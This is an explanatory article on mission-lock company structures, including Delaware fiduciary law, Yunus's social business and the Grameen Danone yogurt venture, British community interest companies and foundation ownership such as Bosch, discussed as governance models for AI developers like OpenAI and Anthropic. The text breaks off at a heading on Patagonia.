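# Social business and mission-locked company structures as governance models for AI companies

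## What does it mean to lock a company's mission?

A mission lock is any legal device that makes a company's stated purpose hard for its owners or managers to change or ignore. Most companies have none, so whoever holds most of the votes can drop the founding purpose. Founders and lawyers have developed several alternatives. The economist Muhammad Yunus proposed the social business, which pays its investors no dividends. Benefit corporations are for-profit companies whose directors must consider a public benefit as well as the owners' returns. In other companies, a foundation or trust holds votes that investors cannot buy. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have both adopted versions of these forms and promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity.

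What a lock has to hold against is easiest to see in a company without one.

### The parts of a company

Tarn Filters, Inc. is an invented company that makes cheap water filters for households whose wells are unsafe. Its founder, Mara, set it up in Delaware, the US state whose corporate law also governs OpenAI and Anthropic. Tarn has issued one million shares. Mara holds 300,000, an investment fund holds 450,000, and the staff hold the other 250,000.

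A share normally carries profit rights and control rights. Profit rights entitle the holder to part of any profit the company pays out, and part of the price if someone buys the whole company. Control rights let the holder vote for directors and on major decisions such as a merger. An ordinary share combines both, so the fund collects 45 percent of Tarn's dividends and casts 45 percent of the votes.

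Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees the people who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. Mara, as chief executive, answers to the board. The fund and the staff together have 70 percent of the votes, so if they agree, they can replace every director, and the new directors can replace Mara.

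The charter is the founding document that a company files with the state. It sets out the classes of shares and must name a purpose, though the Delaware Code accepts "any lawful act or activity". Mara could have written something narrower, such as making affordable filters for households with unsafe wells. On its own, that clause would bind Tarn less than it seems to. If a company acts outside its powers, the Delaware Code allows a challenge by a stockholder, the company itself or the state's attorney general, but not by the households that buy the filters. The stockholders can also rewrite the clause, since a charter amendment ordinarily needs only a proposal from the board and a majority of the votes.

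More usefully for a founder like Mara, the charter can separate control rights from profit rights. Delaware allows a charter to give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. Mara could persuade the other holders to create a single special share that pays no dividend but elects three of Tarn's five directors, and could place it with a trust devoted to clean water. The fund would still collect its 45 percent of the dividends but could no longer capture the board. It also could not remove the trust's directors merely for disagreeing with them, because only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. Anthropic has a share of this type. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a single share that carries votes, has no economic rights and cannot be sold.

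### Stockholders first, with room to spare

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, explains that care means making informed decisions, and that loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's best interests and setting aside one's own. Courts step in over a lack of care only when directors have been grossly negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the board has no conflict of interest and the directors act carefully and in good faith.

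Delaware's judges have interpreted loyalty to the company as loyalty to its stockholders, though it could in principle include loyalty to its customers or its cause. They stated this view, known as stockholder primacy, most bluntly in 2010 in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a case about the classified-advertising website craigslist. According to the law firm Potter Anderson, eBay had acquired 28.4 percent of craigslist in 2004. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest, kept most of the service free and did not want to make more money from it. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive for an unwelcome buyer to build up a large stake. In court they argued that the pill protected craigslist's public-service culture, which eBay would destroy if it bought shares from their heirs.

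The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the pill down. The judge did not believe this account of their motives, and found that they had acted to punish eBay for competing with craigslist. He accepted that the two men sincerely believed craigslist should not be about stockholder wealth, and he admired their wish to serve communities, but held that this belief could not justify the pill either. They had chosen a for-profit form and taken eBay's money, and directors of such a company must promote its value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." The judge added that nobody could have objected if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, but eBay, as an outside investor, was there to invoke the duty.

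The same opinion leaves directors considerable freedom. The judge wrote that, under the business judgment rule, the court will not question a rational view that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular company culture will ultimately benefit stockholders. The statute expressly permits donations, although Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122*, a teaching text, notes that early corporate law put them entirely beyond a board's powers. Tarn's directors may therefore give filters to schools, or charge $20 for a filter that would sell at $30, provided they honestly believe that reputation and customer loyalty will repay the owners in time. In practice, the doctrine mainly restricts directors who openly put others ahead of stockholders. Tarn's directors would run into trouble if they declared, over the fund's objection, that they were keeping the price down for the households' sake and at the stockholders'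 expense.

Scholars still argue over how strict the rule is. *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation* (Miller, 2023) argues that the state's supreme court settled the point long ago and that eminent law professors have spent decades denying it. The dispute matters less for Mara than it might seem, because under either reading a careful board can spend a lot on its mission, but nothing obliges the next board to do the same.

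### A bid far above the market price

Suppose Tarn's shares now trade at $10, and a rival that plans to double the price of filters offers $14 a share. The owners would gain $4 million in total. Before the offer, the directors could defend low filter prices as an investment in Tarn's future value. After it, they have to argue that this future is worth more than $14 a share to owners who could have the cash next month and can vote them out.

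The law restricts directors further if they decide to sell the company. The leading case is *Revlon Inc v MacAndrews And Forbes Holdings Inc* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1986). The cosmetics company Revlon had resisted a bid from Pantry Pride and then agreed to sell to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little, on terms that shut down the bidding. The offer appealed to Revlon's board partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue. The court held that once the company was plainly for sale, the directors had become "auctioneers" whose task was to get the stockholders the best price. A board may look after other groups before that point if stockholders also benefit in some rational way, but it may not favor them during an auction. Lawyers still advise boards on this basis, as in Faegre Drinker's guide *Revlon Duties* (2022,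 updated June 2026).

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how the rules applied to a company that had talked about its mission for years. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) reports that shareholders received an average premium of 38 percent over the earlier market value, worth more than $10 billion to holders other than Musk. The directors bargained hard over the price, and when technology stocks fell and Musk tried to withdraw, they sued to make him pay it in full. They obtained no protection for the staff or for Twitter's stated values, and did not negotiate even a soft pledge about those values.

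Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's board would have breached its duty by refusing an offer so far above its advisers' valuation. Bebchuk and colleagues disagree. The board had a poison pill in place, and until it signed the agreement, Delaware law gave it wide freedom to keep the pill and turn Musk away, or to demand better severance pay as a condition of signing. A reply on the legal site JD Supra points out that the study alleges no breach of duty, and that the board's priorities followed from the law. Bebchuk and colleagues seem closer to the letter of the law, while Gadinis describes how directors see their duty when they have a banker's valuation in front of them.

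Twitter fit a broader pattern. Bebchuk and Kastiel had earlier taken part in two larger studies, one of more than 100 acquisitions between 2000 and 2019 and one of more than 120 during the first two years of the Covid pandemic. In both, corporate leaders generally disregarded everyone except shareholders and themselves. Leaders in the older sample did so even though their companies came under "constituency statutes", state laws that expressly permit directors to weigh the interests of employees and others. Both samples contain only companies that were sold, so they can't be used to measure how often boards rejected bidders to protect a company's mission.

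### How missions drift

Most companies that lose their purpose do so less dramatically. In mission drift, other aims, usually revenue or growth, gradually replace a company's stated purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for their theory of how this happens in companies with many small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their reasoning. An employee with 5,000 Tarn shares would gain $20,000 from the rival's bid and has half a percent of the votes. She may dislike what the rival will do to well-owners, but her shares are unlikely to decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee this raise prices themselves, so that a bidder would have nothing to gain by raising them. Even without a bidder, many directors try to maximize shareholder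 value because they believe they must.

Raising new capital can also shift control of a company, even without a hostile buyer. If Tarn wants $20 million for a factory and sells new shares at $10, it must issue two million of them. Mara's stake falls from 30 percent to 10 percent, and the new shareholders hold two-thirds of the votes. Venture capital funds, which back young companies, also have reason to favor risky strategies over steady ones, because they spread their money widely and count on one or two enormous successes.

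Young companies short of cash also pay their staff in shares. An engineer paid only a salary wants an employer that will still exist in ten years, but if she also holds stock that might make her rich, she has a reason to prefer a more profitable and more dangerous plan. Large commercial partners can create the same pressure, especially when one firm is an investor, supplier and customer at once. If a single retail chain sold most of Tarn's filters and also owned shares in it, Mara would find it hard to say no if the chain asked for a more expensive product line.

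The Harvard chapter argues that scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power are the real danger for AI companies, because they can cripple a company by leaving or withdrawing supply, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. It cites OpenAI, where staff and Microsoft helped to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive in 2023, but concedes that its account of their motives is speculative. Even if that account is wrong, a charter can take votes away from investors and still leave the company dependent on people who want it to grow.

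A founder with a majority of the votes can stop anyone else from changing the company's mission. But the founder can also change their own mind, or die and leave the shares to heirs who never cared about the mission.

### Why AI developers wanted something else

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said that their product could harm people outside the company on a very large scale, and that investors alone would not weigh this harm properly. Stockholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, but their possible gain has no limit, and any further damage falls on people who own nothing in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes both companies as trying to shield their boards from shareholder pressure, on the theory that shielded boards would make safer decisions. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, collects OpenAI's early statements to this effect,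 including a 2017 interview in which co-founder Sam Altman wanted the organization to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole".

### Four questions

Companies with a mission lock differ in dozens of details, but four questions bring out most of what matters:

- Who receives the profit?
- Who appoints the directors?
- Who can change the purpose?
- Who can enforce it?

Tarn is an ordinary corporation, so its stockholders receive the profit in proportion to their shares and elect the directors, through whom they can change the company's purpose. Stockholders also have standing, the legal right to bring a particular lawsuit, when directors neglect their duties to stockholders. If the board stopped serving well-owners and sold more profitable swimming-pool filters instead, the fund would have no reason to complain, and the well-owners would lack legal grounds to challenge the decision.

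If Mara had founded Tarn as a charity, it could still sell filters and earn a surplus, but it would have no owners, and nobody could take the surplus as private profit, which Latsonas treats as the defining feature of the form. In many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors. They owe their duties to the charitable purpose. They can often amend its wording, but money already given for clean water generally stays tied to charitable use. Enforcement is weak because typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue. Neither the donors nor the families with bad wells can sue to make the money reach those families. A charity also has no shares to sell, so Tarn would have to fund its $20 million factory from gifts, loans and its own surplus.

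## What did Yunus mean by a social business?

Muhammad Yunus defined a social business as a company that exists to solve a social problem and supports itself from its sales. He wanted it to be able to sell shares, which a charity cannot do, without ever owing the buyers a profit. Yunus had founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which makes small loans to poor people, mostly women, and he and the bank shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize. He developed the idea of social business in two books, *Creating a World Without Poverty* (2007) and *Building Social Business* (2010).

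### The seven principles

The Yunus Centre's *Seven Principles of Social Business* lists the conditions in a few lines. In paraphrase, with what each one excludes, they are:

1. The company's aim is to overcome poverty or another problem that threatens people, such as bad health, poor schooling or a damaged environment. An ordinary firm that gives part of its profit to good causes does not qualify.
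2. The company pays its own way. An organization that needs new donations every year is a charity.
3. Investors get back the amount they invested and no more. They cannot take dividends or interest, and the same logic forbids them to sell out at a gain.
4. Once the company has repaid its investors, it keeps its profit and spends it on growing and improving. The owners cannot move the money to something else, however worthy.
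5. The company pays attention to gender and the environment, so it cannot help one group of poor people by shutting out women or polluting a river.
6. Staff earn the market wage and work in better conditions than usual. The company cannot keep its prices down by underpaying them.
7. Everyone does it with joy. This excludes grudging duty, though no auditor could test for it.

An accountant could check whether the company covers its costs and whether any money has gone to the owners, but the other conditions require judgment. Humberg and Braun (2014), in *Social Business and Poverty Alleviation*, a study of two Grameen companies, object that a good cause and investors who take no profit do not guarantee any benefit to society. They would rather define a social business by its net effect on people's lives, which is a better test in principle but much harder to apply.

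If Mara had built Tarn Filters on Yunus's principles, she could still have sold $20 million of new shares to pay for the factory. The buyers would get their $20 million back as Tarn earned it, and nothing after that, but they would keep their votes. Humberg and Braun note that investors in a social business remain its legal owners and control it even after it has repaid them. Because Yunus removes investors' profit rights but not their control rights, he relies on them to share the company's goals.

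### Companies owned by the poor

Yunus allows a company to pay dividends only if its owners are the poor or otherwise disadvantaged people it serves, because the dividends then relieve poverty. He calls the no-dividend company Type I and the company owned by the poor Type II.

Grameen Bank is Yunus's example of a Type II social business. Its borrowers buy shares in it, and by 2011 they held more than 90% of the stock and elected nine directors. The government of Bangladesh held the rest and appointed three more directors, including the chair. A Type II version of Tarn would sell its shares to the households with bad wells, who would collect the dividends and could dismiss a board that doubled the price of filters.

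Humberg and Braun expect Type II companies to raise poor people's incomes more than Type I companies, which mainly sell them something useful. Unlike Type I, Type II also gives the people who benefit a vote. But that vote protects the interests of shareholders, which may differ from those of poor people who hold no shares. For example, Tarn's well-owners could vote for a large dividend over a cheaper filter for the next village.

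### Selfless motives and the quarrel over Compartamos

*Message from Prof. Okada* summarizes Yunus's argument that economists misunderstood human nature. People are selfless as well as selfish, he argues, but economic theory and the institutions modeled on it account only for the selfishness, which leads to extreme concentrations of wealth and environmental damage. Yunus would keep profit-seeking companies but wants a second kind of company to compete with them, so that people can act on their other motives in the market too. The University of Bologna's *Social Business* quotes a passage from the 2007 book that describes investors who seek "psychological, emotional, and spiritual satisfaction rather than financial reward".

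People who want that satisfaction can already give to charity. But Yunus says that "a charity dollar has only one life" (quoted in Socialbusinesspedia's *Social Business and Muhammad Yunus*), while a dollar invested in a social business is returned and can be used again.

This explains why investors might accept a low return, but not why Yunus insists on zero. A dispute within microfinance, the lending of small sums to the poor, hardened his position. In April 2007 Compartamos, a Mexican lender that had started as a nonprofit, went public, and its existing shareholders sold about 30 percent of the company for roughly $450 million. Its borrowers, mostly poor women, were paying more than 80 percent interest a year. Yunus publicly attacked the sale, saying that microcredit was supposed to rescue poor people from moneylenders, not create new ones. He argued that once investors may take some profit,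 there is no obvious point at which they will stop.

Vikram Akula, the founder of the Indian microfinance firm SKS, disagreed. Garrette and Karnani (2010), in *Challenges in Marketing Socially Useful Goods to the Poor*, quote his estimate that the poor need $300 billion of credit. He argued that only commercial capital markets could supply that much, and that they would want a significant return. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since no group of philanthropists has $300 billion to lend. But the Compartamos flotation is a weak example of markets supplying that credit, because it sold existing shares, so the money went to the sellers and did not itself pay for any new loans.

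### What the investor gives up

Suppose a retired engineer puts $1,000,000 into Tarn on Yunus's terms, and Tarn repays her in a single payment after ten years. At 3 percent inflation, prices will have risen by a factor of 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.344. Her million will then buy only what $744,000 buys today:

$1,000,000 ÷ 1.344 ≈ $744,000

If she could have earned 7 percent a year elsewhere, she would have finished with $1,000,000 × 1.07¹⁰, or about $1,967,000, so she has also forgone a gain of about $967,000. (She should not add the two losses together, because the 7 percent return would itself have had to cover inflation.)

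To have $1,000,000 in ten years at 7 percent, she would need to set aside only about $508,000 now. In effect, she has lent Tarn $508,000 at the market rate and given it the other $492,000.

Garrette and Karnani's main objection to social business is that Yunus ignores the opportunity cost of capital, the return that the same money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. They argue that a company that covers its bills but not this cost will not attract ordinary investors, so it "is doomed to remain under-funded". In their summary, social businesses need donations to grow, while charities need them to survive.

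Yunus could accept most of that and still say his investor has done better than a donor, who would have given away the full million. But she can reinvest the money only if the company repays her, and inflation reduces its value with each round. After three ten-year rounds at 3 percent inflation, the engineer's million will buy what about $412,000 buys today.

The people who accept such terms usually get something else in return. Time's *Danone's Cheap Trick* describes a factory in Bangladesh from which the French food company Danone never expected to earn money, but where it was learning how to manufacture for poor countries. Jochen Ebert, who managed the launch of that business, similarly says in BCG's *Jochen Ebert on Danone's Social (Business) Experiment* that a small group could try out methods that a large hierarchy would not have produced. The water company Veolia set up its own venture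 with Grameen, and Humberg and Braun found that its top managers called the venture "social R&D". A million dollars is a modest research budget for a multinational, which also gets good publicity.

Danone also let its shareholders take part at very little cost. It created a fund, Danone Communities, which in 2009 kept only 10 percent of its money in social businesses and the rest in risk-free placements, according to Garrette and Karnani. The overall return was expected to be just above the risk-free rate. Foundations are the other natural source of funding. The Grameen Crédit Agricole Foundation has backed Danone's Bangladeshi venture since 2011, and its *Grameen Danone Foods* reports an investment of €630,000.

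### Grameen Danone

That venture, Grameen Danone Foods, is the best-documented test of the model. It began in 2005, when Danone's chief executive, Franck Riboud, met Yunus. In July 2006 Danone's Asian subsidiary and the Grameen group set up a company in Bangladesh, with each owning half. They put in about $1 million, built a small factory near the northern city of Bogra, and agreed to reinvest whatever the company earned.

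The product, Shokti Doi (roughly "strength yogurt"), was a yogurt for children with added iron, zinc, iodine and vitamin A. About 41 percent of Bangladeshi children under five were malnourished at the time. Local farmers would supply the milk, and village women known as Shokti Ladies would sell the yogurt door to door on commission. The partners planned to break even in 2008, run the factory at full capacity by 2010 and eventually build fifty factories across the country.

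Garrette and Karnani describe how quickly this went wrong. The company started in February 2007 with 60 Shokti Ladies, all of whom left in April when the factory stopped production. A new campaign brought the number to 273 by February 2008. The price of milk then doubled that year, according to *Can big business sell nutritious food to poor people?* (Robinson, 2012), and the company passed part of the increase on to its customers. The new pot cost 6 taka instead of 5 but held 60 grams instead of 80, so the price per gram rose by 60 percent. Demand collapsed, and by September only 17 saleswomen remained.

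In 2008 Grameen Danone sold 150 tons of yogurt and made an operating loss of 21 million taka, about $300,000. Garrette and Karnani put the factory's capacity at 3,000 tons a year, while Agnew and Henson, in *Business-Based Strategies for Improved Nutrition*, put it at 1,600 tons until an expansion in 2010. By either figure, more than nine-tenths of the factory's capacity went unused.

The company then turned to the cities. It sold yogurt through ordinary shops, advertised on television and charged more in Dhaka than in the villages. By June 2009 shops accounted for 80 percent of its sales, and most of their customers belonged to the urban middle class. The prices show how far the product moved from its starting point:

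| Year and market | Pot | Price | Price per 100 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, villages | 80 g | 5 taka | 6.3 taka |
| 2008–09, villages | 60 g | 6 taka | 10 taka |
| 2009, Dhaka | 80 g | 12 taka | 15 taka |
| 2014, villages and ordinary city shops | 60 g | 10 taka | 16.7 taka |
| 2014, high-end city shops | 80 g | 30 taka | 37.5 taka |

Robinson concludes that the change kept the company afloat but diverted it from feeding the rural poor. Managers called it a cross-subsidy, in which sales in the city fund sales in the villages. The company did return to the villages, and it had 560 saleswomen by October 2009. Both descriptions seem fair. Nobody at Grameen Danone could collect a dividend, but the company still shifted toward better-off customers because it had to pay for wages and milk.

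Cost pressure had a similar effect on its environmental aims. The company decided against biodegradable cups to save money, and Humberg and Braun found its plastic packaging littering the countryside. The company later introduced a pouch that used less plastic.

Business improved, and in the last quarter of 2010 the company earned its first positive gross margin, meaning that sales covered the direct cost of making the yogurt. But it did not expect to break even until 2012 or 2013, and it had no profits to repay its investors. Estimates of the jobs it created vary. Yunus Social Business' *Grameen Danone Foods Ltd* claims about 1,600 within 30 kilometers of the plant, while Humberg and Braun count just over 500 people with new work or income, including around 175 saleswomen and 230 small farmers. The farmers and saleswomen gained some security but did not earn enough to escape poverty.

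By 2015 the factory was running at about 60 percent of capacity, and daily sales had passed 100,000 pots. A second product, which keeps for 90 days without a refrigerator, sold for 6 taka. Agnew and Henson, writing after more than ten years of operation, found only one factory instead of fifty and judged that the company had still not secured its long-term future.

### Did the yogurt help children?

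Sazawal, Habib and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of micronutrient fortification of yoghurt on micronutrient status markers and growth*, tested the product in a randomized trial at four primary schools near the factory. They assigned 1,010 children aged six to nine to either the fortified yogurt or an identical one without the added nutrients. Each child got a 60-gram cup every day for a year, and neither the children nor the field staff knew which yogurt a child was getting. The Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition, a foundation that had helped develop the recipe, paid for the trial. Grameen Danone supplied the yogurt but had no part in the design or analysis.

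The fortified yogurt had small benefits. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rose slightly in the children who ate it and fell slightly in the comparison group. The difference was 1.5 grams per liter, on an average of about 115. The children who ate the fortified yogurt also grew 5.46 centimeters in the year, while the comparison group grew 5.14. The researchers found no significant difference in weight, zinc levels or iron stores. Iodine and a marker for vitamin A fell in both groups, but less in the fortified one.

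The trial provides little evidence for or against an effect on iron, because only 2.1 percent of the children were iron deficient when it began. Agnew and Henson describe it as showing a benefit for iron-deficient children, which it could not have shown. A larger weakness is that many families refused the final blood test, so the analysis covers 571 of the 1,010 children. Sazawal and colleagues report that the children who dropped out had looked similar at the start to those who stayed.

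The trial has a more basic limit as evidence about the business, because it compared two yogurts that children received free every day under supervision, while Grameen Danone has to persuade parents to pay. Children in the trial ate about 97 percent of the yogurt they were given. Grameen Danone recommends at least three pots a week, less than half the dose in the trial. When Agnew and Henson surveyed 1,000 rural households near the factory, only 6 percent of the children had eaten at least three pots in the previous week. Nearly three-quarters of the households had bought the yogurt at some point, but only 28 percent were still buying it.

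Households that had bought the yogurt in the past week were also better off, with an average weekly income of 2,807 taka, compared with 1,818 taka for households that had never heard of it. This was partly because the saleswomen earned money for each pot they sold, so they went back to families who could afford it. The yogurt can help a child who eats it regularly, but the company has trouble getting it to the children who need it most.

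More recently, Grameen Danone has also distributed yogurt with the help of charities. The Daily Star's *Grameen Danone's 'Milk for School Program' recognised for outstanding social impact* (2025) describes a scheme with Heifer International that gives free yogurt to 2,245 schoolchildren. The company's managing director, Dipesh Nag, told Rabbi in *Bridging gaps through social enterprise* that school attendance had risen from 76 to 94 percent. The interview was part of a sponsored campaign and mentioned no comparison schools, so it is weak evidence that the yogurt itself raised attendance. Free distribution solves the problem of parents who cannot pay, but it relies on charity, which Yunus set out to replace.

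### Was the no-dividend rule to blame?

Companies that wanted a profit had much the same trouble. Garrette and Karnani compare Grameen Danone with two of them. Procter & Gamble developed a powder that purified ten liters of water for 10 cents and launched it across Pakistan in 2004, but only about 5 percent of buyers bought it again. The company gave up the next year and began selling the powder at cost to aid organizations. The lens maker Essilor thought it would need 1,000 vans to sell glasses in India's villages, and by 2010 it had eight. All three firms assumed that poor families would buy a product because they needed it, but the families had too little money to pay what it cost to make and deliver.

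Grameen's venture with Veolia, which sold arsenic-free water in rural Bangladesh from 2009, was also losing money when Humberg and Braun studied it. They point out that Grameen's successful businesses made customers better off almost at once, because Grameen Bank's loans replaced more expensive ones and Grameenphone's mobile phones saved people time and travel. The yogurt and the clean water, by contrast, were new expenses whose health benefits might take years to appear. A family that had always drunk from its well for free now had to pay about 3 taka for ten liters. Mara would face the same difficulty selling her filters, whatever her charter's rules on dividends.

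The rule does seem to limit growth. It leaves a company with corporate sponsors and philanthropists as its main sources of capital, and Humberg and Braun doubt that anyone without a multinational's money and expertise could copy Grameen Danone. But in a report written with Yunus, the consultancy BCG names Grameen Shakti and the Grameen GC Eye Care Hospital as businesses that have reached significant scale and pay for themselves. According to Danone's *Social innovation funds*, Danone Communities had supported 16 enterprises by 2025, which together reach 16 million people a day. Yunus and Danone both have a stake in these claims, and neither claim shows how a social business could raise billions.

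### Who enforces the principles?

Grameen Danone is an ordinary private limited company. Some countries have legal forms that cap dividends by statute, but Yunus's principles are not law. The company's promise to pay no dividends rested on an agreement between two shareholders who together owned all of it. If both had decided to pay dividends, the families who bought the yogurt would have had no vote. Kleemann and Humberg conclude that social business needs a deliberate regulatory framework and rigorous monitoring because of its risks.

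Yunus has instead attached conditions to the use of his name. The Yunus Centre's *YSBC FAQ* explains that universities opening a Yunus Social Business Centre sign an agreement with his office in Dhaka and commit to the seven principles. That gives him some influence over people who want to be associated with him, but not over anyone else, since "social business" is too common a phrase for him to own. Grameen Danone is also listed in the nonprofit B Lab's directory of certified B Corps, in an entry for *Grameen Danone Foods Limited* dated November 2018, but that private certification does not forbid dividends.

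A system that depends so much on one man's reputation is vulnerable if he loses his position, as Yunus did in 2011. That March, Bangladesh's central bank ordered his removal as managing director of Grameen Bank. It argued that Yunus, then 70, had passed the retirement age of 60 and that it had never properly approved his reappointment. The High Court upheld the order within a week, the Supreme Court rejected his appeal, and he resigned in May. His supporters saw the order as political revenge. He had tried to start a political party in 2007, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, had publicly accused microlenders of living off the blood of the poor.

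The state did all this with only a few percent of the shares. It could do so because Grameen Bank existed under a special law of 1983, which required the central bank's approval for the choice of managing director. The nine directors elected by the borrowers went to court on Yunus's side and lost. In 2013 parliament replaced the 1983 law with one that tightened the government's control. The borrowers still owned nearly all of the bank, but they had no power over the law that governed it.

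## Which other company forms limit profit or protect control?

Yunus's ban on dividends lasts only as long as a company's investors choose to keep it. Lawmakers and founders elsewhere have made such promises harder to withdraw. Some legal forms limit what owners can take out of a company, while others don't restrict profit but deny votes to anyone who might sell the company or change its purpose.

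### Limits on profit

Since 2005, British law has offered the community interest company (CIC), a form close to the social business. A CIC trades, borrows and hires like any other company, but it must benefit a community, which can be the whole population or a group such as the residents of one town. The government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, updated in April 2025, sets a loose test, which a company passes if a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit that community.

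The rules on money are much stricter. Every CIC has an asset lock, which reserves its assets for its purpose rather than for its owners. It can sell a building at full market value, but can give one away only to another asset-locked body, such as a charity, or for the community's benefit. Dividends to private shareholders may not exceed 35 percent of its profits. If it buys back their shares, it can pay no more than it originally received for them.

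Suppose Tarn Filters were a CIC and made a profit of £2 million. It could pay out at most £700,000, and the investment fund, with 45 percent of the shares, would collect at most £315,000. The other £1.3 million would stay in the company or go to the community. If Mara wanted something closer to Yunus's rule, she could choose stricter articles (a British company's internal rules) that allow dividends only to asset-locked bodies. Private investors would then get back only their capital.

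Unlike the owners of Grameen Danone, Tarn's shareholders could not later agree to drop the rule. A CIC can dissolve or become a charity, but it cannot become an ordinary company.

The lock has gaps. A CIC can pay normal commercial interest on its loans, since a 20 percent cap applies only to interest that depends on the company's performance. It can also pay its directors reasonable salaries. Shareholders keep their votes, so a new majority could replace Tarn's board and raise the price of filters, as long as a reasonable person might still see some benefit to the community.

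A public official, the CIC Regulator, enforces the rules. Each CIC must report every year on what it has done for its community and how it has consulted the people affected. The Regulator can investigate a company, but the guidance describes a "light touch" office that does not actively supervise individual companies and expects to use its investigative powers rarely. There were 37,081 CICs in 2024–25, up 12 percent in a year, according to Plinth's *What is a Community Interest Company (CIC)?*, which cites the Regulator's annual report.

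The United States has no exact equivalent. The low-profit limited liability company sounds similar but has no fixed cap on payouts. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* counts eight states that offer it, and legislators in one of them, Rhode Island, have repeatedly tried to abolish the form.

A company limited by guarantee goes further than a dividend cap because it has no shareholders. Its members each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. They choose the directors and can amend the articles, but they have no shares that could earn a dividend or be sold to a bidder. Many British nonprofits use this form, and so does the health insurer Bupa.

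Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler proposed this form for AI companies in a piece for Warwick Business School, written after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in 2023. They argue that outsiders cannot easily take control of a company without shareholders, but accept that someone would have to keep the membership impartial. Tate runs NAG, a software company whose main product belongs to a group with this structure. Their proposal does not cover funding, although such a company, like a charity, would have no shares to sell.

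Cooperatives limit the return on capital in another way. Their members are the people who use the business, such as its customers, workers or suppliers. Each member usually has one vote, however much they have invested, and shares in the surplus according to how much they buy, work or supply. A cooperative resembles Yunus's Type II company and protects outsiders just as poorly.

### Foundations that own companies

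Steward-ownership is meant to keep the votes permanently with people or bodies bound to the company's purpose, which none of the forms above does. These holders cannot sell their votes for private gain. *Steward Ownership*, a set of German lecture slides by Sanders, reduces the model to two ideas, that stewards control the company and that profit is a means to an end.

The oldest large-scale form is foundation ownership, in which a nonprofit holds a controlling stake in a business. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) compares about thirty examples. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the German optics company Zeiss, and the Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes the Firefox browser. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk is publicly traded, but its foundation has 77 percent of the votes and only 28 percent of the economic rights.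 Outside investors therefore receive most of the dividends but cannot sell the company without the foundation's agreement.

A foundation that owns a company can sometimes sell it. The Zeiss foundation's charter obliges it to keep running its business, but Britain's Wellcome Trust had more freedom. Its trustees decided that a medical charity should not have all its money in one drug company, and in 1995 they sold their remaining shares in Wellcome to a competitor, Glaxo.

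Foundations may also fail to spend the money on their cause. A Danish government survey found that 64.4 percent of the country's enterprise foundations made no distributions in 1982. Denmark passed a law in 1984 that requires reasonable distributions, and its regulators enforce it. In one case, a foundation owned all of a company but received only 6 percent of the company's surplus, and the regulators told the foundation to use its power as shareholder to get more.

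American law restricts foundation ownership of companies more tightly. Since 1969, a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one donor or a few, has generally had to sell down any stake above 20 percent of a business or face a tax of up to 200 percent. Congress wanted to stop rich families from using charities to shelter their companies. An exception, which the food company Newman's Own uses, requires the foundation to own the whole business and receive all its net operating income. Public charities, which draw on a wider range of donors, face few such limits, so the Mozilla Foundation can own its company.

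### Bosch

Robert Bosch founded his engineering company in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942. His will outlined three possible ownership structures, according to stewards.gr, and his executors chose the one that separates voting rights from financial rights. The family still owned the whole company in 1964, then began gradually transferring ownership to nonprofit bodies. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) announced the last step.

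Nearly all the money goes to that foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, which holds about 94 percent of the shares and spends its dividends on health, education and other causes. A nonprofit that the family founded holds another 5.4 percent, and the company itself holds the rest.

The foundation has no votes because it has transferred them to a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which has 93 percent of the votes and 0.01 percent of the economic rights. The family kept a 0.001 percent stake that carries the other 7 percent of the votes. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that this separation lets the foundation work for the common good without calling the company's own business practices into question. The separation also prevents a foundation short of cash from forcing Bosch to pay a larger dividend.

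A small group of business figures runs the Industrietreuhand. In April 2026 Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the retailer Otto, replaced a partner whose own company had begun to compete with Bosch. The managing partner, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, also chairs the Bosch supervisory board, so he helps exercise the owner's powers and also leads the board that oversees management.

The Industrietreuhand could probably undo the arrangement. German law generally lets three-quarters of the votes amend a limited company's articles, and the family's 7 percent could not block an amendment. But the partners would have little to gain, because the proceeds of any sale would go almost entirely to the foundation, which has no vote. They would also be acting against their mandate, since the founder's will, according to Bosch, makes them responsible for protecting the company's long-term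 existence and financial independence.

### Patagonia

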